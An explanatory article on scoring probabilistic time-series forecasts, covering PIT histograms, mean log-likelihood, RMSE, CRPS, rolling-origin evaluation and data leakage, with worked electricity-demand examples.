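# Evaluating probabilistic time-series forecasts with mean log-likelihood, RMSE and paired tests over rolling windows

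## Probabilistic forecasts, rolling windows and the two measures

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a future value instead of a single number. Weather services, central banks and power-grid operators use such forecasts because their decisions depend on how far off the central guess might be. To evaluate a forecaster, an analyst compares a long series of its distributions with the values that then occurred. The analyst usually does this with historical data, hiding the later values, forecasting them and scoring the results. Two common measures are mean log-likelihood, which scores the whole distribution, and root-mean-square error (RMSE), which scores only its centre.

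A forecaster might predict electricity demand in Great Britain at six tomorrow evening with a normal distribution that has a mean of 25 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 1 GW. These numbers are invented, but their scale is about right. According to the *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), its day-ahead forecast missed by 813 megawatts on average that month. Demand ranged from 12.9 to 31.0 GW over the same month. For normal errors centred on zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average miss implies a standard deviation of 1.02 GW.

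This forecast can fail in two ways. Its centre can be wrong, as when demand is repeatedly near 26.5 GW but the forecaster states 25. The spread can also be wrong even when the centre is right. If errors of 2 or 3 GW occur far more often than a standard deviation of 1 GW implies, an operator who sized the reserves by it will hold too little. The second mistake is easy to make. NESO's error averaged 1.6 GW on 5 July, twice the monthly figure, so a forecaster who stated 1 GW every day would probably have been overconfident on some days and too cautious on others.

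Some terms now. The predictive density is the probability density that the forecaster states for the future value before seeing it. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The point forecast is the number used in place of the distribution when a single value is required. Here it is always the predictive mean, $\mu$.

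### Calibration and sharpness

It takes many outcomes to judge whether a forecaster's stated distributions are right. If demand comes in at 27 GW, two standard deviations above the mean, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the simplest check on it is interval coverage. The central 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, here from 23.4 to 26.6 GW. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 90% of such intervals over a few hundred days should contain the outcome.

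Coverage tests one interval at a time, whereas the probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole distribution. The PIT is $u = F(y)$, where $F$ is the predictive cumulative distribution function, so $u$ is the probability the forecaster gave to values no higher than the outcome $y$. If demand had been 26 GW, $u$ would be 0.84. If the forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below the stated 10% point, another tenth between the 10% and 20% points, and so on, which makes a histogram of the PIT values flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. The same histogram gives the coverage of the 90% interval, which with 20 bins is the share of PIT values in the central 18.

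Each kind of failure changes the histogram's shape differently. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) plots the histogram for forecasters whose stated standard deviation is 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times the correct value. The table shows what these cases imply for normal distributions and includes a biased forecaster.

| What the forecaster states | PIT values in lowest tenth | PIT values in highest tenth | Coverage of 90% interval | Shape |
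|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 10% | 10% | 90% | Flat |
| Standard deviation ¾ of the true one (overconfident) | 17% | 17% | 78% | U |
| Standard deviation 5/4 of the true one (underconfident) | 5% | 5% | 96% | Hump |
| Mean half a standard deviation too low (biased) | 4% | 22% | 86% | Rising slope |

A slope is the PIT histogram shape that people misread. If PIT values pile up near 1, outcomes kept landing high in the forecast distributions, so the forecasts were too low.

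Gneiting and colleagues wrote only that a U-shaped PIT histogram "often" goes with distributions that are too narrow, and errors in the mean can produce one too. Suppose a forecaster states the right standard deviation every day but sets the mean one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the rest. About 20% of PIT values then land in each outer tenth, which looks like overconfidence even though only the means are wrong.

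A flat histogram is even weaker evidence. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean of that distribution varied from case to case, averaging 0 with standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knew the current mean and forecast the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored the current mean and always forecast the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both produced flat histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes respectively, so calibration does not distinguish them.

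In the demand example, the second forecaster is climatological, predicting every half-hour that demand will fall within its usual range with the usual frequencies. These forecasts match the long-run frequencies but are almost useless for deciding which power stations to run tomorrow. They lack sharpness, which is the concentration of the predictive distributions regardless of the outcomes. In the simulation, the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were 4.65 wide, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes a gap of this kind entirely to the information behind the forecasts, because only one forecaster looked at today's weather.

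Sharpness alone is not enough either, since anyone can state a tiny standard deviation. Gneiting and colleagues proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This rule does not settle the choice between two real models when one is slightly better calibrated and the other slightly sharper, which is often the case. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared models across several kinds of forecasting task and found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy can lead to substantially different preferences between them. An analyst needs a single score to rank the models.

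### The two measures

Suppose there are $n$ forecasts, with predictive densities $p_i$, predictive means $\mu_i$ and outcomes $y_i$. Mean log-likelihood is the average natural logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred:

$$\text{mean log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i).$$

Higher is better, and the unit is the nat. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap between point forecast and outcome:

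$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i-\mu_i)^2}.$$

A lower RMSE is better, and RMSE has the same unit as the data, here gigawatts. Three evenings of demand illustrate both measures. The forecaster gives a normal distribution for each evening and, expecting unsettled weather on the third, doubles the standard deviation for that evening.

| Evening | Stated mean | Stated SD | Outcome | Squared error | Density at outcome | Log density |
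|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 25.5 | 0.25 | 0.352 | −1.044 |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 0.242 | −1.419 |
| 3 | 26 | 2 | 28 | 4 | 0.121 | −2.112 |

The squared errors average 1.75, so the RMSE is 1.32 GW. The log densities average −1.525 nats. If the forecaster had stated a standard deviation of 1 GW on the third evening too, the outcome would have been two standard deviations out instead of one. Its log density would have been −2.919, and the mean log-likelihood would have dropped to −1.794. The RMSE would still be 1.32 GW, because its formula doesn't include the stated standard deviation. The two measures can therefore disagree about which of two models is better.

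The log score distinguishes the simulated forecasters that the PIT could not. Gneiting and colleagues reported it as a penalty, with the sign reversed. In the convention used here, the ideal forecaster averaged −1.41 nats and the climatological forecaster −1.75. RMSE also distinguishes these two in this case, with expected values of 1 and 1.41. With mean log-likelihood, forecasters also get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe.

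### Rolling the origin forward

The scores are valid only if each forecast is made without knowledge of what came next. The standard way to get many such forecasts from one history is a loop called rolling-origin evaluation, or time-series cross-validation.

1. Choose a forecast origin, the last time point whose data the model may use, and fit the model to data up to that point.
2. Forecast the next few values. The horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the value in question.
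3. Score each forecast against the value that occurred.
4. Move the origin forward by a fixed number of time points, the step size, and start again. Stop when there are no outcomes left to score.

*Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) illustrates the loop with a series of 25 observations. The first origin is observation 15, from which the model forecasts observations 16 to 18. The origin then moves forward one observation at a time until it reaches 22, from which the model forecasts 23 to 25. This gives eight origins and 24 forecasts, eight at each horizon. A single split at observation 22 would have given one forecast at each horizon, and an outlier in the last three observations could have made a poor model look good.

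Two stretches of data move forward in this loop, and forecasters call both of them windows. The estimation window is the past data to which the analyst fits the model at one origin. The forecast window is the stretch of future values that the model predicts from that origin and the analyst then scores. "Rolling window" can refer to either. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, reserve the term for an estimation window of constant length. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) instead numbers its rolling windows by forecast origin and averages errors over them. Its RMSE formula averages the squared errors over all origins and horizons, then takes the root once. Taking the root within each forecast window and averaging the roots gives a number that is usually smaller and never larger.

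An estimation window can expand or keep a fixed length. With an expanding window, Svetunkov's model has 15 observations at the first origin and 22 at the last. With a fixed window, the oldest observation drops out whenever a new one enters. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a comparison of methods on British day-ahead prices, uses fixed windows of 364 days for one of its questions and 728 for another. Expanding windows suit short series, which have little data to spare. Fixed windows suit processes that change, where old data become misleading, though Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the choice hardly matters for models that already give the distant past little weight. The analyst must also decide whether to refit the model at each origin or fit it once and feed it the newer data. Refitting is usual for classical statistical models and rarer for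 large machine-learning models, which take too much computation to retrain.

Forecast windows overlap when the step size is smaller than the window length. *Expanding window approach*, a software guide, uses 18-month forecast windows and moves the origin 18 months each time, so every month is scored once. Many studies let windows overlap to get more forecasts. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested 24 forecasting set-ups on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, from 48 origins seven days apart, each with a 30-day forecast window. Each set-up made 1,440 forecasts per home over a test period of only 359 days. Most days appear in four or five forecast windows, so an unusual day counts against a model in each of them.

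Averaging over all horizons can also hide which models are best at each one. In Neupane's benchmark, Chronos-2, a pre-trained forecasting model used without any training on the Erbil data, had the lowest error one day ahead, but two combinations of different models had the lowest errors at 30 days. Both measures are therefore worth computing separately at each horizon that matters to the user.

### How the future leaks in

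Outside time series, machine-learning models are usually tested with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the observations at random into, say, ten groups, fits the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. With a time series, this puts later observations into the training data, so a model tested on Tuesday's demand may have trained on Wednesday's. Because neighbouring days resemble each other, filling in a missing Tuesday between a known Monday and a known Wednesday is much easier than forecasting it. Neupane plotted the autocorrelation of daily use for three Erbil homes, and in two of them it stayed near 0.5 at lags of up to two weeks.

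Random cross-validation is valid, however, for models that predict a stationary series only from its own recent values and whose errors are uncorrelated, according to work that Hewamalage and colleagues review. They suggest it for short series, where a rolling origin would leave very little data for the first fits.

Normalising or smoothing a whole series before splitting it also causes leaks, because it carries information about later values into earlier ones. The British price study avoided this by filling gaps in the inputs to its tabular models with medians computed inside each estimation window. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of another leak in data preparation. They trained a small neural network on 1,462 days of temperature data and cut the series into input–output sequences either before or after splitting it. Under ten-fold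 cross-validation, cutting before splitting lowered the RMSE from 2.89 to 2.30 in the worst case, an apparent improvement of 20.5%. With a single chronological split, the distortion was typically under 5%. These results come from one series and one type of model, and the folds were consecutive blocks, so the 20.5% does not estimate the effect of random splitting. Even the ten-fold runs that split first trained on blocks later than the one under test.

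No choice of forecast origins can prevent leakage from pre-training, because the analyst controls which data a model receives at each origin but not which data it was pre-trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets through 22 pre-trained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. Leakage can occur even when the exact test series is absent from the training data, because a model trained on German share prices through the crash of 2020 has learned something about American share prices in the same weeks.

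Even when two models have run over the same origins with no leaks, the one with the higher mean log-likelihood or lower RMSE may not be the better forecaster. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Ecological Forecasts*, Simonis, White and Ernest used three models to forecast counts of desert pocket mice from 200 successive origins, 12 counts ahead each time. A seasonal model had the best average log score. But when they scored the next 12 counts, which they had held back, a non-seasonal model did best. Its earlier PIT values had piled up at the upper end, a sign that its forecasts ran too low, and the new counts happened to be low. Two hundred origins are better evidence than one, but their forecast windows overlap heavily and come from a single history, and the models might have ranked differently on another.

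## How mean log-likelihood scores a forecast

Mean log-likelihood averages the logarithm of the forecast density at each outcome. Averaging the densities themselves rewards overconfidence. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Over many days, a forecaster who stated that distribution would average 0.282, while one who stated the same mean with a standard deviation of almost zero would average nearly 0.399. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, also finds that averaging raw densities favours a very narrow forecast placed where the true density is highest.

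### The true density has the best expected score

Taking logarithms removes the incentive. Let $q$ be the true density of the outcome $Y$, and $p$ the density that the forecaster states. On average, $p$ scores worse than $q$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(Y)] = \int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy,$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x=1$. Putting $x = p/q$ and integrating over the values where $q$ is positive gives

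$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q\,\ln\frac{p}{q}\,dy \;\le\; \int q\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)dy = \int p\,dy - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The shortfall is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same density. This makes the log score strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the result for the log score to 1952. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution with the right mean scores as well as the true one.

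The term $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(Y)]$ is the same for every model, so the expected gap between two models is the difference between their divergences from the truth. An analyst can estimate this gap without knowing the truth. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason for using the measure. But because the common term is unknown, an analyst can't tell from a score of −1.525 nats how much a model could still improve.

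Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how other forecasts rank. All real models are wrong to some degree, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different strictly proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data. Choosing the log score over other strictly proper scores therefore requires a further argument, which usually starts from locality.

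### Only the density at the outcome counts

A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. Among smooth scores, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper one with this property. The reason is easiest to see with a finite number of outcomes. Let their true probabilities be $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and let the forecaster receive $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. If honesty is optimal, the forecaster cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$, which requires

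$$q_i\,s'(q_i) = q_j\,s'(q_j).$$

With three or more outcomes, $q_i$ and $q_j$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one. So $x\,s'(x)$ must equal the same constant $c$ for every $x$, and integrating gives $s(x) = c\ln x + d$. With only two outcomes, $q_j$ is always $1-q_i$, so the condition is weaker and other scores satisfy it. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits the result to a 1979 paper by Bernardo, and *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) states the version for densities on the real line. The second paper also shows that new proper rules exist if the score may use derivatives of the density at the outcome, but only when the highest derivative is of even order.

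People disagree about whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) compares two forecasters who gave that outcome the same probability but spread the rest differently. Their log scores are the same, but a score that uses the whole distribution gives them different results. Defenders of locality consider the probability placed on other outcomes irrelevant. Critics would say that if the outcome was 26.9 GW, a forecaster who expected 27 GW was less wrong than one who expected 15 GW.

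### Width and standardised error

For a normal forecast the log density splits into pieces:

$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) \;-\; \ln\sigma \;-\; \frac12\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

The first term is a constant, −0.919. The width term, $-\ln\sigma$, falls as the stated standard deviation $\sigma$ grows. The last term depends on the standardised error, which is the gap between outcome and mean divided by $\sigma$, and it rises as $\sigma$ grows. On the third evening of the earlier example, demand was 2 GW above the stated mean. With a standard deviation of 2 GW, the width term was −0.693 nats and the error term was −0.5 nats. With a standard deviation of 1 GW, they would have been 0 and −2 nats.

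Now suppose the forecaster states the same $\sigma$ every time. The squared gaps average to RMSE², so

$$\text{mean log-likelihood} = -0.919 - \ln\sigma - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma = \text{RMSE}$ as the best constant width, with a score of $-1.419 - \ln \text{RMSE}$. Subtract the first expression from this best score, write $r = \sigma/\text{RMSE}$, and the loss from stating the wrong width is

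$$\text{loss}(r) = \ln r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac12.$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of outcomes scored with normal densities of constant width, even if the errors are not normal.

| Stated SD is wrong by a factor of | Loss if too narrow (nats) | Loss if too wide (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 1.33 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 2.901 | 0.654 |

Small errors in width lower the score very little, since the loss near $r=1$ is about $(r-1)^2$. The overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals covered only 78% of outcomes stated three-quarters of the right standard deviation and loses just a tenth of a nat. For large errors, a forecast that is too narrow loses more than one that is too wide by the same factor. Halving the right width ($r=0.5$) loses 0.807 nats and doubling it ($r=2$) loses 0.318, because the error term grows with $1/r^2$ when the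 forecast is too narrow, while the width term grows only with $\ln r$ when it is too wide.

This asymmetry results from the shape of the normal distribution as well as from the log score. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that it also holds when forecast and truth are both Laplace, exponential, Weibull or gamma distributions that differ only in scale. The asymmetry reverses for inverse gamma distributions and disappears for Cauchy distributions.

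The best constant width may still be a poor choice if some days are harder to forecast than others. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 GW on half the days and 1.5 GW on the rest, the RMSE is 1.12 GW. A forecaster who states a standard deviation of 1.12 GW every day gets a mean log-likelihood of −1.53 nats. A forecaster with the same means, and therefore the same RMSE, who states the correct standard deviation for each day gets −1.28, about 0.25 nats higher.

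Because width matters so much, a model can also gain log-likelihood by overstating its uncertainty about its parameters. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 simulated points whose noise grew with the explanatory variable. Their model assumed constant noise, so its predictive distributions were mostly too narrow. Its 95% interval for the slope, whose true value was 1, ran from 0.63 to 1.07. They then inflated the model's uncertainty about its parameters, which widened the predictions and raised the mean log-likelihood on 10,000 new points. The best-scoring version had a slope interval from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so an analyst who chose the model by its score would have concluded that the data might show no relationship at all. That version's predictions were closer to the truth, but its higher score was not evidence about the slope.

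### Reading a gap

A gap of 0.1 nats means that the better model assigned the outcomes about 10.5% more density per observation, as a geometric mean, since $e^{0.1} = 1.105$. These factors multiply, so over 100 observations the better model assigned the whole record about 22,000 times the density. Even a ratio this large could come from a handful of days, and it doesn't show how much the gap would vary over another 100 observations.

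Du prefers base-2 logarithms, which give scores in bits instead of nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, and a lead of one bit means twice the density on the outcome. A lead can also be read as a betting gain. If one forecaster sets fair odds from its predictive distribution, another can repeatedly bet its whole fortune at those odds, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities. Each bet multiplies the fortune by the bettor's probability for what happened divided by the odds-setter's. With a mean lead of 0.1 nats, the bettor's fortune grows by 10.5% per bet in geometric mean.

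Only gaps between scores can be interpreted this way. The score itself depends on the units, because a density is probability per unit of the outcome. Converting demand from gigawatts to megawatts divides every density by 1,000 and lowers every log density by 6.908 nats. The scores for the two versions of the three-evening forecast fall from −1.525 and −1.794 nats to −8.433 and −8.702, but the gap is still 0.269. A percentage improvement in mean log-likelihood is therefore meaningless, since the same gap is 15% of the worse score in gigawatts and 3% in megawatts. A score above zero doesn't indicate an error, because densities exceed 1 when the distribution is narrow in the chosen units.

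Du proves that the difference between two models' scores stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of variable, not just a change of units, provided the analyst converts the densities correctly. If a model forecasts the logarithm of demand, its density for demand is its density for the logarithm divided by demand. Forgetting that division when demand is near 25 GW adds about 3.2 nats to the model's score, far more than any plausible difference in skill.

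### Paths of several steps

A forecast window usually holds several values, which can be scored in two ways. The marginal, or step-by-step, log-likelihood adds or averages the log density of each value on its own. The joint log-likelihood is the log density of the whole path, so it also accounts for how the values move together.

Suppose a model forecasts demand at six and at seven in the evening, each with a standard deviation of 1 GW. An evening that is colder than expected at six will probably still be colder than expected at seven, so the two errors are correlated, here with a coefficient of 0.8. When demand is 1 GW above the mean at both hours, the joint log density is −1.88. When it is 1 GW above at six and 1 GW below at seven, the joint log density is −6.33. Adding the hourly log densities gives −2.84 in both cases. On average, the correct joint log density exceeds that sum by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)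 = 0.51$ nats for each pair.

Whether to use the marginal or the joint likelihood depends on the decision. An operator who needs enough capacity at each hour can work from marginal distributions. One who must fill a battery for the whole evening needs the distribution of the total, whose standard deviation is 1.90 GW with the correlation and 1.41 GW without it. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* (Jewson, 2018) argues that ignoring the correlation gives forecasts with autocorrelated errors too much credit, and therefore recommends the joint likelihood with the full covariance of the errors. The paper leaves open whether this changes rankings in practice.

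Comparing one model's joint score per step with another's marginal score is the worse mistake, and it is easy to make. Many neural forecasters generate a path one step at a time. Their joint log-likelihood is the sum of one-step log densities, each computed using the actual earlier values. For a perfect model of a random walk with normal steps of standard deviation 1, the joint log-likelihood averages −1.42 nats per step. The same model's marginal log-likelihoods over horizons 1 to 24 average −2.56 nats, because uncertainty accumulates. The comparison can therefore show a lead of 1.14 nats per step between identical forecasts.

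### Models without a usable density

Many forecasters return samples, quantiles or a single number, so the analyst has to build a density from that output before computing the log-likelihood. The score then depends partly on how the analyst built the density.

If a model outputs samples, one way to estimate the density is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each sample and averages the bumps. Outside the range of the samples, the estimate depends almost entirely on the width of the bumps. With 100 samples and an outcome 1 GW above the largest, normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.3 GW give a log density of −9.9, and bumps of 0.5 GW give −6.8, counting only the nearest sample. Another option is to fit a normal distribution to the samples, which discards any skew or second peak. Even if the model's true predictive distribution is normal and exactly right, fitting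 a normal to 10 samples lowers the log-likelihood by 0.15 nats on average, compared with 0.01 for 100 samples, so a model that supplied 10 samples would score lower on average than an identical one that supplied 100.

Quantile forecasts have the same problem in the tails. If a model outputs its 10% and 20% quantiles, the average density between them is 0.1 divided by the distance between them. But if its outermost quantiles are 10% and 90%, a fifth of outcomes should fall outside them when the model is calibrated, and the analyst has to assume a density for that region.

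A model that outputs only a point forecast has no density. If the forecast is treated as putting all its probability on one number, its log score is minus infinity as soon as it misses. An analyst can add an error distribution estimated from the model's past errors, but must then report the score as belonging to the model and error distribution together. If each model gets a normal error distribution with the constant width that gives it the best mean log-likelihood, then mean log-likelihood and RMSE rank the models in the same order.

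The opposite failure occurs when outcomes repeat exactly. Deshpande and colleagues cite two papers from 2005 showing that a continuous density on discrete data can push the score arbitrarily high. If it rains on half of all days and the gauge reads exactly zero on the others, a forecaster can put 1% of the probability into a spike at zero a millionth of a millimetre wide. The density there is 10,000 per millimetre, so every dry day scores at least 9.2 nats, and every wet day loses only 0.01. Making the spike a thousand times narrower adds 6.9 nats to each dry day and 3.5 to the mean, although the forecast of rain is no better. Rounded data allow the same inflation with a spike at every recordable value, and a flexible neural network can learn such spikes in training without anyone intending it. Scoring probabilities instead of densities prevents this. Each forecast is scored on the probability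 it gave to exactly zero, or to a value that rounds to the recorded one. Every model in the comparison needs to be scored the same way.

If a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, its log-likelihood is minus infinity. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead Airbnb guests book, added $10^{-16}$ to the shares in its divergence formula to avoid dividing by zero. If an analyst used that constant as the floor for forecast probabilities, an outcome the model had ruled out would score −36.8 nats. With a floor of one in a million, it would score −13.8. Buchweitz and colleagues report that defenders say the threat of an infinite penalty makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, while opponents say the tiny probabilities people insert to avoid it are arbitrary.

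### The case for CRPS

The usual alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which works from the cumulative distribution function $F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same unit as the data. CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It doesn't require a density, so it can be computed from samples, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error.

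CRPS is also more robust than the log score. When an outcome lies far from a normal forecast, the log score falls with the square of the distance, while CRPS rises only in proportion to it. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 1 GW, which is right on ordinary days, but on one day in 100 the outcome is 6 GW from the forecast mean. That day alone lowers the mean log-likelihood by 0.17 nats, as much as many real gaps between models, and raises the mean CRPS by about 9%. The Airbnb study chose CRPS because it does not become extremely large when the fitted distribution gives an observed value a low probability. Waghmare and Ziegel also consider it an advantage that CRPS rewards a forecast for putting more probability close to the outcome.

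By convention, machine learning benchmarks mostly score probabilistic forecasts with CRPS rather than log-likelihood. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the metrics of 12 forecasting benchmarks, including itself, and none uses log-likelihood. Of the seven that score probabilistic forecasts, six use CRPS and the other uses a quantile loss. The format of the forecasts is a large part of the reason. *LiveHouse-TS* accepts many kinds of model, converts each output to a mean, a median and a fixed set of quantiles, and treats a point forecast as a distribution with no spread. Scoring these outputs by log-likelihood would require many extra assumptions about their densities. Developers also increasingly train models on CRPS, and *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) lists examples that include several recent models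 of the atmosphere.

CRPS also has practical problems, though milder ones. A common estimate from $M$ samples averages $|X-X'|$ over all $M^2$ pairs, including each sample paired with itself. For a correct normal forecast, this makes the score about 10% too high with 10 samples and 1% too high with 100. Dividing by $M(M-1)$ instead, as Waghmare and Ziegel do, removes the bias. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) used an unbiased version with 10 samples per case and found that three language models given background text beat three time-series models given only the numbers.

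When forecasts are given as quantiles, analysts approximate CRPS by averaging the pinball loss. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, this loss is the distance between the outcome and the quantile, multiplied by $\alpha$ when the outcome is above the quantile and by $1-\alpha$ when it is below. In the Erbil household benchmark, Neupane averaged over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. For a correct normal forecast, this formula gives a value about 9% too high, because the loss is largest at the central levels and the average includes only those, although Neupane described the result as a slight understatement of CRPS. The bigger drawback is that two models with the same nine quantiles get the same score, however different their tails are.

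### The reply for log-likelihood

Du's main objection to CRPS is that it can reward a forecast that gave almost no probability to the outcome. In a case modelled on Du's example, demand depends on whether a large factory is running, so forecasts have two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 GW. Relative to some reference level, forecaster A puts half the probability near −1 GW and half near +1 GW, while forecaster B puts half near 0 and half near 2 GW. If the outcome is exactly 0, A gets the better CRPS, 0.47 against 0.51, even though B had a peak there and A gave it almost no probability. B has the better log score, 0.7 against −48.6. A does well on CRPS because CRPS is best when the outcome is at the forecast's median, and A's median is in the gap between its peaks.

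The example is a fair warning about forecasts with several peaks, but it is weaker than it seems as a general argument. Du calls a score "implausible" if it can ever favour the forecast with the lower density at the outcome, which nearly assumes locality. Someone who wants a score to give credit for near misses will reject that premise. The example is also consistent with CRPS being proper, because a forecaster who states the true two-peaked distribution still has the best expected CRPS.

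A stronger objection to CRPS is that its ranking of two forecasts can change when the variable is transformed. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, then converts both to wind power, which varies with the cube of speed. For speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other has the better CRPS for power, although the conversion doesn't change the information in either forecast. The difference in log score is the same for both variables. CRPS also gives more weight to periods when outcomes are more variable. For a perfect forecaster, an evening with a standard deviation of 2 GW contributes four times as much to the average CRPS as one with 0.5 GW. The same proportional error in the forecast's width also increases the score by four times as much. That may suit an operator whose costs depend on the size of the error in gigawatts, but the log score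 weights days more evenly, which is better for an analyst who wants to know how well a model forecasts each day.

CRPS has an advantage over the log score when some outcomes matter more than others. If the user cares mostly about peak demand, for example, the analyst can weight the CRPS integral towards high values and the score stays proper. Buchweitz and colleagues note that simply weighting the log score makes it improper, and that the corrected versions are less intuitive.

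Log-likelihood remains common where models output densities directly. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) uses log scores for economic forecasts, calling them the broadest measure of density accuracy, and also reports CRPS. Language modellers use the log score almost exclusively, according to Buchweitz and colleagues, partly because it is tractable when the set of possible outputs is enormous. A score based on distance would also mean little there, because one word isn't close to another in the way that 26.9 GW is close to 27 GW.

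A disagreement between the log score and CRPS is informative because the log score penalises forecasts more for being too narrow, and CRPS penalises them more for being too wide. For a correctly centred normal forecast, halving the right standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 8%, and doubling it raises the expected CRPS by 16%. The log score, as the table above showed, penalises halving far more than doubling. Buchweitz and colleagues found this pattern in rankings of forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths in the United States, and from the M5 competition on retail sales. Forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on log score as on CRPS, and those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high on CRPS as on log score. One Covid forecaster came sixth on log score and second on CRPS, while another came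 fourth on log score and eighth on CRPS. If model A wins on mean log-likelihood and model B wins on CRPS, the first thing to check is whether B's intervals are too narrow.

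## What RMSE measures, and when the two measures disagree

RMSE uses only the predictive mean, which is the right number to use because no other point forecast has a lower expected squared error. If the point forecast is $m$ and the outcome is $Y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-m)^2.$$

We can split the error $Y-m$ into $(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y]) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-m)$. When we square this and take the expectation, the cross-term is zero, which leaves $\operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-m)^2$. The forecaster can't change the variance of the outcome, so $m=\mathbb{E}[Y]$ minimizes the expected squared error.

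Over many forecast origins, the second term divides again. Let $\mu^*$ be the mean that an ideal forecaster would state given everything knowable at the origin, and let $g$ be the gap between the model's forecast and $\mu^*$. Nothing known at the origin helps to predict $Y-\mu^*$, so it is uncorrelated with $g$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu^*)^2] + (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

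These terms are the irreducible noise, the squared bias and the forecast variance. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Forecast variance is scatter around the ideal mean, caused, for example, by estimating a model's parameters from a short history. This scatter does not depend on the standard deviation of the model's predictive distribution.

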